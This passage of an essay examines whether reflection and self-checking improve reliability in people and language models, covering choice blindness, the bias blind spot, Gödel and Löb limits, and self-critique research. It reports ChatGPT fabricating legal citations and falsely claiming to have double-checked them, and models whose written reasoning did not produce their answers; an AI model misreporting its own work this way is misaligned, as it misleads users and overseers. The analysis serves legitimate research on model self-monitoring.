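Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, investigated this silence. They swapped eight of each participant's choices on a screen and measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but correctly identified 84% after the researchers revealed the trick. Their pupils had widened after unreported swaps as well as reported ones. Of the ten participants who reported nothing during the task,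 nine said they had taken the swaps for part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

Grassi and colleagues conclude that the participants were far less blind than earlier experiments suggested. Their second experiment, in which 23 people chose between faces, supports this less strongly. Those participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't reported at the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Their pupils still widened, but that doesn't prove they were aware of the swaps. Unspoken detection therefore probably explains only part of the original result.

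This makes choice blindness weaker support for Kornblith than it seemed in 2005, because someone who knowingly invents a reason isn't mistaken about her own mind. The experiments still show that a fluent and specific explanation may have nothing to do with how the choice was made. A listener can't easily tell this from the explanation, whether or not the speaker knows it.

Research on bias tests more directly whether people can find their own errors by looking for them. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with their fellow students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and said how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves,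 while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

Some of these students were no doubt right about themselves. But if half of the 91 really were better than average, more than 30 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and only 19 admitted it. Many didn't recognize the error in themselves, even though they read a description of it just after making it.

People see the same bias more easily in others than in themselves. In another of the studies, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence, and the experimenter randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The students in those pairs then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. They rated the influence at 4.30 for their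 partner and 3.57 for themselves. The difference was smaller, and not statistically significant, when they rated a "self-protective" tendency instead.

The blind spot doesn't cover every fault. People didn't rate themselves as less prone than others to procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. These faults are easy to notice, at least afterwards. Pronin and colleagues think this partly explains the result, but they couldn't fully separate its effect from that of embarrassment, because the biases that are hard to notice also tend to be less flattering.

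Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, adds that people rely heavily on introspection when they assess their own bias, even though bias tends to work unconsciously. Someone who looks inward for a bias she can't observe will find nothing, whether or not she has it. Like the investigations in the circularity argument, her search can't give an unfavorable result, so feeling unbiased is no evidence of being unbiased.

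### Nagel's comparison with chatbots

Nagel accepts much of this but finds a tension in Kornblith's position. If reflection is an ordinary mental process, it is puzzling that it gives people such a flattering impression of itself, and that they have a capacity that seems to improve their beliefs but generally doesn't. She looks for an answer by examining when reflection works, using chatbots as a new kind of subject.

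Her first example, ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, fits Kornblith's description of confabulation almost perfectly. On her view, ChatGPT could not introspect, so its account of what it had done was not based on the process that had produced the cases. Researchers have since tested whether models can observe any of their internal states. She also mentions a "double-check" button that Google added to its chatbot Bard in September 2023, which was meant to colour well-supported statements green. Reviewers found that it marked obvious fabrications green even when the first web page it linked to contradicted them.

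Chatbots did much better when they worked through a problem before answering. Nagel cites tests of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on arithmetic word problems for children aged 9 to 12. In one problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. PaLM answered 50 after seeing one solved example that gave only the answer, but when the example showed its working, PaLM wrote out the subtraction and addition and got 9. Over the whole set of problems, showing the working raised its score from 17.9% to 58.1%. With no example, adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised its score from 12.5% to 43.0%.

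PaLM could already do the individual sums and treat buying apples as addition. Writing out the steps put the intermediate results in its context, which made the right answer easier to predict. Nagel accepts this as reflection in a loose sense, because the model draws on its other beliefs. She distinguishes it from reflection on a belief that has already been formed.

She demonstrated the difference with OpenAI's GPT-4 and a problem she had invented about how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. With no restriction on its answer, GPT-4 reasoned step by step to the right number, 39. When she asked how it had got there, it described those steps accurately. She then set the same problem but demanded an answer in one short sentence, and GPT-4 gave 61. When asked to explain this, it gave two more wrong answers. It first calculated 41, then called that a mistake and added 23 pizzas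 for slices it had supposedly overlooked, for a total of 64.

This is one problem and one model, so it illustrates her claim but doesn't establish it. Her other results for models date from 2020 to 2023 and are out of date. Language models now solve nearly all school problems of this kind, and developers train them to reason at length without a special prompt. Reflection on finished answers has also improved, at least in some models. Tang and colleagues found that o1-mini gained accuracy by criticising and correcting its own answers, so GPT-4's failure with the pizzas is not a fixed property of language models. Experiments in which models followed a suggested answer without mentioning it also give more reason now to doubt that a model's written steps are the ones that produced its answer.

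### Why people reflect at all

In the second half of her chapter, Nagel argues that reflection makes more sense as part of a conversation. People rarely ask "why do you believe that?" when they would simply take your word for something, such as your dog's name. They ask when they need to be convinced, and a good reply leads them to the conclusion by steps they can accept.

Here she relies on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that human reasoning developed for argument. People are lazy and one-sided when they argue for their own opinions, but fairly strict when they assess arguments for conclusions they don't already accept. This does little harm in a group whose members disagree, because they scrutinize each other's biased arguments. A person thinking alone doesn't have that check.

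Nagel cites research on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Small groups did far better on it than individuals, even when no member had the right answer at the start and they began by arguing over two wrong ones. Groups of like-minded people don't have this advantage, and tend to accumulate arguments for the view they already share.

On this account, Kornblith can be right about what solitary reflection does for the person reflecting. If she reached her belief by sound reasoning, going over it again won't make her more accurate. But it may help her convince other people of something true, and if they know enough to object and don't, she has a legitimate reason to be more confident. If her belief was a mistake, she will probably invent support for it, but spelling it out gives other people a chance to see where it goes wrong.

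The account also addresses the puzzle about the flattering impression. People assume the reasons that come to mind are the ones they had. They are sometimes wrong, but in most conversations this does no harm, because the listener wants good reasons and rarely cares where they came from. Legal citations are an exception, since a citation is useless unless it comes from a real case, and its wording doesn't show whether it does. Nagel thinks this is why ChatGPT invented citations so readily, and why a human legal assistant would not.

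### What makes reflection more than ratification

Even a person alone can do more than ratify her belief, because she can look for new evidence, some of which may be in memories she didn't consult the first time. In *The Cognitive Philosophy of Reflection*, Stephens and Tjøstheim (2020) argue that Kornblith defines reflection too narrowly. They include deliberate reasoning, working memory and memories of past events, and conclude that reflection in this wider sense often improves reliability, especially in new situations. The dispute is partly about what "reflection" means, since Kornblith objects to claims about attending to a belief, while Stephens and Tjøstheim describe what a person can do once she attends to it.

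She can also change her method. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda, who sounds like a typical feminist, and judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Counting the people who fit each description will reveal the mistake, but asking again how well each one suits Linda won't. Nagel reports that twenty-minute tutorials on the relevant rules didn't improve people's answers to problems of this type, whereas tutorials on resisting the impulsive answer improved them greatly. The participants apparently knew the rules already and needed a prompt to use them.

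It also matters when people are asked for reasons. They generally judge more accurately if they expect, before deciding, that they will have to justify the decision. If they are asked only afterwards, they are more likely to look for support for what they decided. When Nagel asked GPT-4 to explain its answer of 61, it did abandon that answer, but only for other wrong ones. Asking it to solve the problem again might have worked better, though Jin and colleagues' models often repeated their errors even when they couldn't see their first answer.

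Another person's objection can supply new evidence and a different method, even when the thinker doesn't suspect a mistake. The objector needn't be more reliable than she is, as long as the objector makes different mistakes. An imagined opponent may help a little by prompting her to use something she already knows, but can't tell her anything new.

Kornblith is therefore right that attending to a belief doesn't by itself make it more reliable. Any improvement comes from something that the original error didn't affect. His stronger claim, that reflection is almost useless, holds at most for people who reflect alone and go back over the same grounds.

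### Whether models differ from people in kind

People and language models seem to differ only in degree in their ability to catch errors. Both can produce fluent reasons that played no part in their answers. Both tend to support an answer once they have given it, and both do better on hard problems if they work through the steps first. New evidence or a different method can help either.

In some ways a model has an advantage over a person, because its written steps stay in its context word for word, while people have to remember theirs. But it is worse at saying where something came from. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave false reasons for a choice, whereas ChatGPT reported a database search that never happened, a kind of mistake people seldom make about what they did a minute ago. A log of the model's tool use would correct this mistake, so this doesn't seem to be a difference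 in kind either.

Stepping back in Korsgaard's sense may be different in kind, since it requires a thinker who really faces the question "shall I believe this?" Error rates can't show whether a language model is such a thinker, because a model could correct every mistake it made without being one, and people who are such thinkers regularly endorse their mistakes.

The largest practical difference between a person and a model is in who objects to their reasoning. A person's colleagues have read different books and made different mistakes, and if one of them convinces her that she is wrong, she will probably remember it the next day. A developer can have a second copy of a model criticise the first, but both copies have the same weights, and neither will retain the correction unless someone stores it or trains the model on it.

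## What theorems about self-reference show and do not show

Experiments can measure how often rechecking an answer helps, but they can't show whether a thinker could ever prove that its own reasoning is sound. Between 1931 and 1955, the logicians Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb proved theorems about systems of axioms that answer a version of that question. Several recent papers apply these theorems to language models.

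### What a theory cannot prove about itself

In logic, a theory is a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from it. The theories that matter here have axioms a program could recognise and enough arithmetic to describe simple calculations. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, such as 0 ≠ 0. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every sentence in its language.

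Gödel found a way to describe proofs in arithmetic by giving every sentence and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another is then a question about numbers, which a program can answer by checking the proof line by line. This yields an arithmetical formula, Prov(S), which is true if the theory proves the sentence S. If ⊥ is a contradiction, ¬Prov(⊥) expresses the theory's consistency.

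Gödel then constructed a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to ¬Prov(G). If the theory proved G, it would also prove Prov(G), because it can verify the proof. But Prov(G) contradicts G, so a consistent theory doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent theory of this kind has sentences it can neither prove nor disprove.

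The second theorem comes from carrying out the same argument inside the theory. PA can prove "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it could derive ¬Prov(G) and therefore G, which a consistent theory can't do. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it is, and the same holds for any stronger theory with recognisable axioms.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that a theory's proof of its own consistency would be worthless, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem matters more for what it implies about other theories. The mathematician David Hilbert had hoped to prove strong theories consistent with much weaker ones. But if set theory can't prove its own consistency, a weaker theory can't prove it either. A stronger theory might,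 though this would hardly reassure anyone who already doubted set theory.

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If there were such a formula, True(S), we could construct a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(L), which would be true if and only if it was not true. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for all of its own sentences.

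### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a counterpart to Gödel's sentence: a sentence H equivalent to Prov(H). Does the theory prove it? Löb answered three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, with a more general theorem:

If a theory proves Prov(S) → S, then it proves S.

Since the theory proves Prov(H) → H, it also proves H.

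The formula Prov(S) → S means that if a theory proves S, then S is true. According to Löb's theorem, the theory proves this formula only for the sentences it already proves, though one might expect a good theory to prove it for every S.

The proof resembles a well-known trick with the sentence "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and the moon is made of cheese. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Arithmetic avoids this disaster because it can't define truth. Löb put provability in its place and ran a similar argument:

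1. Construct a sentence C that the theory proves equivalent to Prov(C) → S.
2. If the theory proves C, it proves Prov(C) → S. It also proves Prov(C), because it can verify its own proof, and so it proves S. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(C) → Prov(S).
3. By assumption, the theory proves Prov(S) → S. It therefore proves Prov(C) → S.
4. This is equivalent to C, so the theory proves C.
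5. It then proves Prov(C), and by step 3 it proves S.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when S is ⊥. The formula Prov(⊥) → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬Prov(⊥), which expresses consistency. If a theory proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also shows why a consistent theory can't prove Prov(S) → S (if S is provable, then S is true) for every sentence S. If it did, it would prove every sentence, including 0 ≠ 0. It can prove Prov(S) → S only when it also proves S.

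A consistent theory can even prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent. One example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it can't refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though it proves its own inconsistency.

### Agents that have to trust their successors

Löb's theorem creates a problem for an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some theory T, that the action achieves its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It arises when the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It would also arise if the agent left a decision to its later self.

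The agent would like to argue that whatever its successor does will achieve the goal, because the successor will do b only if it has proved in T that b achieves the goal. This argument infers that a sentence is true from the fact that T proves it, and by Löb's theorem T supports that inference only for sentences it already proves. The agent would have to establish in advance that each action open to the successor achieves the goal, which is the work it wanted to delegate. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to trust the successor the Löbian obstacle. "Tiling" refers to agents building similar agents, which build similar agents in turn.

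The agent can approve the successor if it reasons in a stronger theory than T, one that proves Prov(S) → S for everything provable in T. But the successor then has a weaker theory than its parent, and by this method can approve only a successor with a still weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that considering one desirable property alone is rarely enough, because an argument that successors will keep that property relies on other features of the agent, which successors must also keep.

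Developers of self-modifying systems usually rely on tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit their own code and favour changes that raise their scores on programming benchmarks. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, but Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

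### Knowing one's own probabilities approximately

One partial solution is to replace proof with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) considers a system that assigns a probability P(S) to every sentence S, including sentences about P itself.

A system that assigns consistent probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities, can't know all of its own probabilities exactly. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "P(D) is less than 1/2". If P(D) is less than 1/2, a system with exact self-knowledge is certain of this, and therefore certain of D, so P(D) is 1. If P(D) is 1/2 or more, the system is certain of that, and therefore certain that D is false, so P(D) is 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

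Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for slightly less. For every sentence S and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(S) < b, then P("a < P(S) < b") = 1

The system is then certain of each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but can be uncertain of the exact value. For example, P(D) can be exactly 1/2. The system is then certain that P(D) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but gives even odds on whether it is below 1/2. Christiano and colleagues proved that an assignment with this property exists, but their proof gives no practical way to compute one.

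A system with this property has nearly complete knowledge of its own opinions, but it could still be 99% confident of the wrong date for a treaty while being certain that its confidence was between 98% and 100%.

### Trusting one's later opinions

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) goes further with a procedure that a computer could in principle run. The procedure assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them every day as a separate program proves theorems and releases them. Each probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The procedure sets these prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

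From this condition Garrabrant and colleagues derived a form of self-trust. Let P_n be the prices on day n and f(n) some later day. For sentences S_n that an efficient program can list, and suitable thresholds p_n, the property is roughly

P_n(S_n | P_f(n)(S_n) > p_n) ≳ p_n

If the system learned today that its later probability for a sentence would be above 70%, it would give the sentence a probability of at least about 70% now. The exact form is

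E_n[1(S_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(S_n) > p_n)] ≳ p_n · E_n[Ind(P_f(n)(S_n) > p_n)]

Here E_n is the expected value on day n, and 1(S_n) is 1 if S_n is true and 0 if it isn't. Ind is 0 if the later price is at or below p_n, and rises smoothly to 1 as the price goes from p_n to p_n + δ_n, where δ_n is small. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks towards zero as n grows. A sharp threshold would allow paradoxical sentences like D, so the smooth one plays the same role as the margin in Christiano's result.

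The system comes to expect its later opinions to be at least as good as its present ones. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this trust, because the system never proves that those opinions are true. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so on any particular day the trust could be badly misplaced.

The system's trust in its later prices also depends on an external program that proves theorems. Traders can profit from bad prices only because that program eventually settles some of the bets. If the program starts from a false but consistent axiom, the prices will come to reflect the axiom's consequences, and the system will still trust its later prices. The result also does not apply to current language models, because nothing in their training ensures that they meet the condition about traders.

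### Forecasts and measurements of oneself

Another limit appears when a system can read a forecast of its own behaviour. Suppose a program predicts whether a model will answer yes or no, and puts its prediction in the model's context. If the model always gives the opposite answer, the prediction will be wrong either way. A faster or more sophisticated predictor would also fail, as would the model if it made the forecast itself. Alan Turing used the same technique in 1936 to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

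The argument fails if the model never sees the forecast. It can also fail if the model responds to the forecast gradually. Suppose the model says yes with probability g(p) after seeing a forecast that it will say yes with probability p. If g is continuous, at least one forecast is correct, because g(p) = p for some p. For example, if the model says yes with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is exactly right, though not very informative. But no forecast is correct for a model that switches abruptly, always saying yes if p is below 1/2 and no otherwise. The theorem therefore rules out a predictor that works for every system in every arrangement, but most models asked to predict their own answers aren't set up to contradict the prediction.

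The physicist Thomas Breuer proved a related result about measurement in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). An observer who is part of a larger system can't distinguish all of that system's present states. The observer's record of a measurement is a state of the observer, and the rest of the system can differ while this record stays the same. The proof covers both classical and quantum physics.

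For a finite system, counting is enough to show that a monitor smaller than the whole system cannot have a different record for every state of that system. If a monitor has 10 bits of memory inside a system of 30 bits, it has 1,024 possible records for about a billion possible states, so each record has to cover about a million states on average. Adding another monitor to observe the first makes the whole system larger, so the same limit applies.

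However, a monitor can catch an error without distinguishing every state, because one bit is enough if it differs between right and wrong answers. Breuer's theorem rules out a complete self-report, but it leaves open whether a language model could accurately report the one feature that matters for a particular answer.

### Papers that apply the theorems to language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the simplest version of the claim in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that models produce). They state Gödel's second theorem and add that language models, "as complex formal systems, inherit this limitation." They conclude that a model can't verify the consistency or logical correctness of its own generation process. But they don't identify any axioms or rules of inference that would make a model a formal system.

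Li and colleagues' examples suggest a different explanation for most errors. In one, a model states that Joe Biden became president in 2020, but he took office in January 2021. This date isn't undecidable, and anyone can look it up. They also blame logical errors on a model writing one token at a time without seeing the finished text. This is more plausible, but it has nothing to do with Gödel, and the model would be able to see the whole text on a second pass. Their last reason is that a model can't determine in advance when it will stop, but a developer can guarantee that it will by setting a maximum length.

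*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) states the assumptions these theorems require. It represents the reasoning part of a model as a consistent theory with recognisable axioms and enough arithmetic, and counts a logical sentence as solved if the theory proves or refutes it. Under these assumptions, some sentence remains unsolved however far the system expands, and the system can't certify all its own proofs. The theorems apply to such a system, but the paper gives no evidence that any actual language model is one.

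His proof also has a gap. He shows that the theory neither proves nor refutes a certain sentence, and infers that the system can't solve it at all. But he defines solving a task more broadly, as producing a valid solution. The inference needs the further assumption that proof or refutation is the only way to solve a logical task. Without it, a system might give the right answer about a sentence it couldn't prove.

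Even if we grant this assumption, the practical effect could be tiny. Majumdar measures capability by the probability that a system solves a randomly chosen task, and the unsolved sentences might almost never be chosen. His main result, that improvements must eventually shrink towards zero, doesn't depend on logic. It holds for any system whose share of solved tasks never falls, because that share can't exceed 100%.

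Buono (2026) makes a much stronger claim in the draft *A Non-Formulable Theorem*. He argues that every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system, including an AI system, has a theorem about its own limits that it can't originate but could understand if somebody supplied it. One of his definitions contains a serious mistake. He assumes that a program can decide whether a sentence is derivable because it can list all possible derivations. The list will eventually include a derivation if one exists, but if none exists, the search may never end. For consistent theories with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems, no program can decide derivability in every case.

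Buono's main argument is that a system's rules act on terms and not on the rules themselves, so the system can't produce statements about its own rules. But Gödel's coding, which Buono also uses, was designed to get around this obstacle by turning statements about rules into statements about numbers. Peano arithmetic, for example, can't prove that it is consistent, but it can prove that it has this limit if it is consistent.

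In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) argues for an unavoidable limit without relying on Gödel's theorems. He models a language model as an auction in which internal components with partial knowledge compete to influence the answer. He wants the answer to report their knowledge truthfully, express no more confidence than they supply, use every relevant component and be the best that the available knowledge allows. He proves that no way of combining the components can satisfy all four conditions when they all compete over a fact that they share.

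Karpowicz derives this from explicit assumptions about how the components combine, and describes conditions under which the conflict disappears. He calls the comparison with Gödel "a historical analogy" and says his results don't follow from Gödel's. He also warns that his theorem doesn't show an answer is false, since an overconfident model can still be right. One can dispute whether a real network resembles an auction, but researchers can investigate that by studying networks.

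### What prevents the transfer

To apply Gödel's theorems to a language model, we first have to decide what counts as one of its theorems. If we count the sentences it asserts, which is the obvious choice, we get an inconsistent theory. A model may affirm a claim in one conversation and deny it in another because the wording has changed. It may also accept premises and reject what follows from them. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, but a model that gives two dates for the same treaty can still add correctly.

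The theorems don't stop an inconsistent model from vouching for itself. Gödel's second theorem allows an inconsistent theory to prove its own consistency, and ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked *Varghese*, a court case it had made up.

We could instead treat the network as a computation and describe it in a formal theory. One theorem might be that the network produces a certain token when given a certain input. All such theorems could be true even when the network falsely wrote that *Varghese* was a real case. Buono's observation that AI systems can run as finite syntactic systems shows only that they can be described in this way. Gödel's theorems would limit what the theory could prove about computations in general, but we couldn't use them to determine which of the network's answers were right.

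The theorems apply directly when a model writes formal proofs and a program checks them against fixed axioms. If the axioms are consistent and strong enough, no proof that the program accepts will establish their consistency. But the program can still check whether line 40 of a proof follows from the earlier lines. Gödel's construction depends on this, because he built Prov(S) from a computable relation between proofs and sentences.

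The same difference appears within PA. If PA is consistent, it can prove that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols, because there are only finitely many candidates to check. It can do this for any other fixed length, but it can't prove the single statement that covers all lengths.

A useful monitor needs even less, since it can flag wrong answers more often than right ones without proving that it never makes mistakes. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 would violate none of these theorems, even if the same model had written the answers. We can't use theorems about provability to predict how often a model will repeat a particular mistake, so the problem of shared errors remains.

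The theorems also give no reason to prefer an outside checker. Set theory can prove that PA is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Its consistency could be added as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory would have the same limitation, and so would every further extension with recognisable axioms. An outside checker that reasons in a formal theory is no better able to certify itself than the system it checks.

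In *Mata v. Avianca*, the clerk who checked *Varghese* had no proof that the court's records were free of error. The check worked because the records contained information that ChatGPT lacked. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, is more relevant here than theorems about self-reference, because it limits what further processing can add without new information.

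## Whether checking can find what answering missed

If a model can recognise a flaw in its own answer, why did it produce the flaw? Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) raised this question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, after training OpenAI's language models to write summaries and criticise them. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the setting is a video game. The story names the game, Minecraft, so the mistake didn't come from a lack of information.

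Saunders and colleagues say that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This seems to conflict with the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing a message can't add information to it.

### What the data-processing inequality limits

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. The inequality applies when a third quantity, Z, depends on X only through Y. If Y is a photograph of a scene X, for example, Z might be a photocopy of the photograph. The inequality is

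I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

so the photocopy can't show more of the scene than the photograph does.

To apply this to self-critique, let X be the right answer to a question, Y the model's first answer and Z its critique of that answer. The critique then seems unable to carry more information about the right answer than the first answer did. Suppose the right answers to a set of questions are "yes" and "no" equally often, and a model answers 70% of each kind correctly. Each of its answers carries, on average, about 0.12 bits of information about the right answer, and settling the question takes one bit. A critic that received only the model's "yes" or "no", without the question, would have only those 0.12 bits and could do no better than leave the answer alone.

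But a language model's critique doesn't depend on the first answer alone. The critic also has the question in its context, and it has the weights that produced the answer. If T is the right answer, Q the question, W the weights, A the first answer and C the critique, the inequality becomes

I(T; A, C) ≤ I(T; Q, W)

The weights count as a variable because they depend on what the training text happened to contain. Randomness in token selection adds no information about the right answer because it is unrelated to it. The first answer and the critique together can therefore contain no more information about the right answer than the question and weights do, but the critique can contain information that the first answer lacks. If the question and weights together determine the right answer to each yes-or-no question, the limit is one bit, and the first answer contained only 0.12 bits.

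In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) discuss the same objection to training a model on its own judgements of its output. They accept that this training can't create information the model lacks, but they write that the leading explanation for why it might still work is that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is difficult to reach. If so, the obstacle would be computation rather than missing information.

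### Why one pass leaves something over

Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,051. The question fully determines the answer, but a person who divides 8,051 by each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to reach 83, unless they notice that 8,051 equals 90² − 7². Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication.

A check can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one. Suppose a model is asked to factor a number and proposes 81 × 99. Multiplying gives 8,019. If that isn't the original number, the proposal is wrong, but the correct factors are still unknown and the model has to search again. The check is useful because it prevents the search from stopping too soon.

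A single attempt can also miss an answer that the model might give on another try. When a model answers the same question many times, its answers often differ, and some may be right. A check that tends to pick the right ones will improve the result, even though the same weights produced both the answers and the check.

### Measuring the gap

Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities in the same model: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and flawed ones (D), and writing critiques (C). To put all three on one scale, they had the model write two answers and measured the quality of the one that the discriminator or the critiques favoured. For critiques, a person judged how serious the valid criticisms of each answer were. A program did this on tasks with known answers. The gaps are then

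GD = quality of the discriminator's choice − average quality of an answer

GC = quality of the choice based on critiques − average quality of an answer

CD = quality of the discriminator's choice − quality of the choice based on critiques

Each model was trained on all these tasks together so that the critic would have the same knowledge as the generator. The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The same model could therefore select better answers than it produced on average.

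The CD gap was positive for summaries and a logic puzzle, meaning that models were better at telling that an answer was poor than at explaining why, but it was negative for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap didn't shrink in larger models, which Saunders and colleagues take as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they don't put into their critiques. They also mention that a discriminator might instead recognise a particular person's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be flawed, without having noticed any flaw.

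Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a more general measure, the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J(f) is the average score of a generator f's answers. The verifier g gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, for example by discarding everything below a threshold. The gap is how much the average improves after reweighting. In self-monitoring, f and g are the same model.

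A model that is right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question x, it divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gap_rel(f, g) = E_x[(J_x(f[w(û_g)]) − J_x(f)) / (U_max − J_x(f))]

J_x is the average score on question x, U_max is the highest possible score, and E_x averages over questions. If a model answers a question correctly in 70% of its attempts and in 82% of the attempts that pass the check, the gap is 12 points and the relative gap is 12/30, or 40%.

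Neither gap measures epistemic distance directly. If a model gets a question wrong in every attempt, even a perfect verifier has no right answer to keep, so the gap is zero. A zero gap can therefore mean that the verifier missed the errors or that it had no right answer to choose.

### Easy to check in theory, hard in practice

Song and colleagues collected 128 answers to each question from models that had only been pre-trained, and had each model check its own answers. On maths problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. Larger models benefited more. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, the gain from checking, as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training.

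Sudoku should favour checking even more, because solving a puzzle requires a search while checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of them, and selecting among its answers added 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, even though the prompt explained how to check a solution. Song and colleagues suspect that pre-training data contains many worked examples of checking maths but few of checking sudokus.

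On trivia questions, by contrast, checking improved the score by less than one percentage point at every model size, though the largest Qwen-2 model had answered only 41% of the 3,610 questions correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that a model either learned a fact in training or didn't, and that checking uses the same knowledge as answering.

Recent evidence suggests that models can recognise some facts that they can't recall. *The Future of Facts* describes an experiment in which eight models were trained on sentences stating invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the right answer themselves. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

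The same pattern appeared with real facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 could give the final score of a professional basketball game from around 2013 about half the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Making the model reason for longer didn't close the gap.

However, the experimenters supplied the wrong scores, and GPT 5.4 would probably reject fewer errors of its own. This might explain why the models that Song and colleagues tested gained so little from checking their own trivia answers, though those models were also older and weaker.

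Models can also accept answers they should reject. When the researchers trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models began producing the new answer but accepted both as correct. A model used as a monitor after such training would approve an outdated date as readily as the current one.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues propose that hidden knowledge comes from the probability a model assigns to a complete response. They show that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method is efficient in every case. But calculating the probability of an existing response is easy.

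A model that always picks the most likely next token can miss its own most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten continuations are equally likely, so each complete response has probability 0.06. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete response has probability 0.36. The model picks A and ends up with one of the less probable responses.

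Huang and colleagues call any process "sharpening" if it shifts a model towards the responses that it rates most highly itself. For a question x and a starting model π_base, the ideal sharpened model gives the response

π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x; π_base)

where r_self is the model's own rating of a response y. Their main case is the simplest rating, the logarithm of the response's probability:

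r_self(y | x; π_base) = log π_base(y | x)

In one test, researchers drew 50 responses to each question from a model and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than always selecting the most likely next token. On competition maths problems, Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, tended to assign higher probabilities to its right responses than to its wrong ones. Developers can train a model on the selected responses so that it gives them in a single pass.

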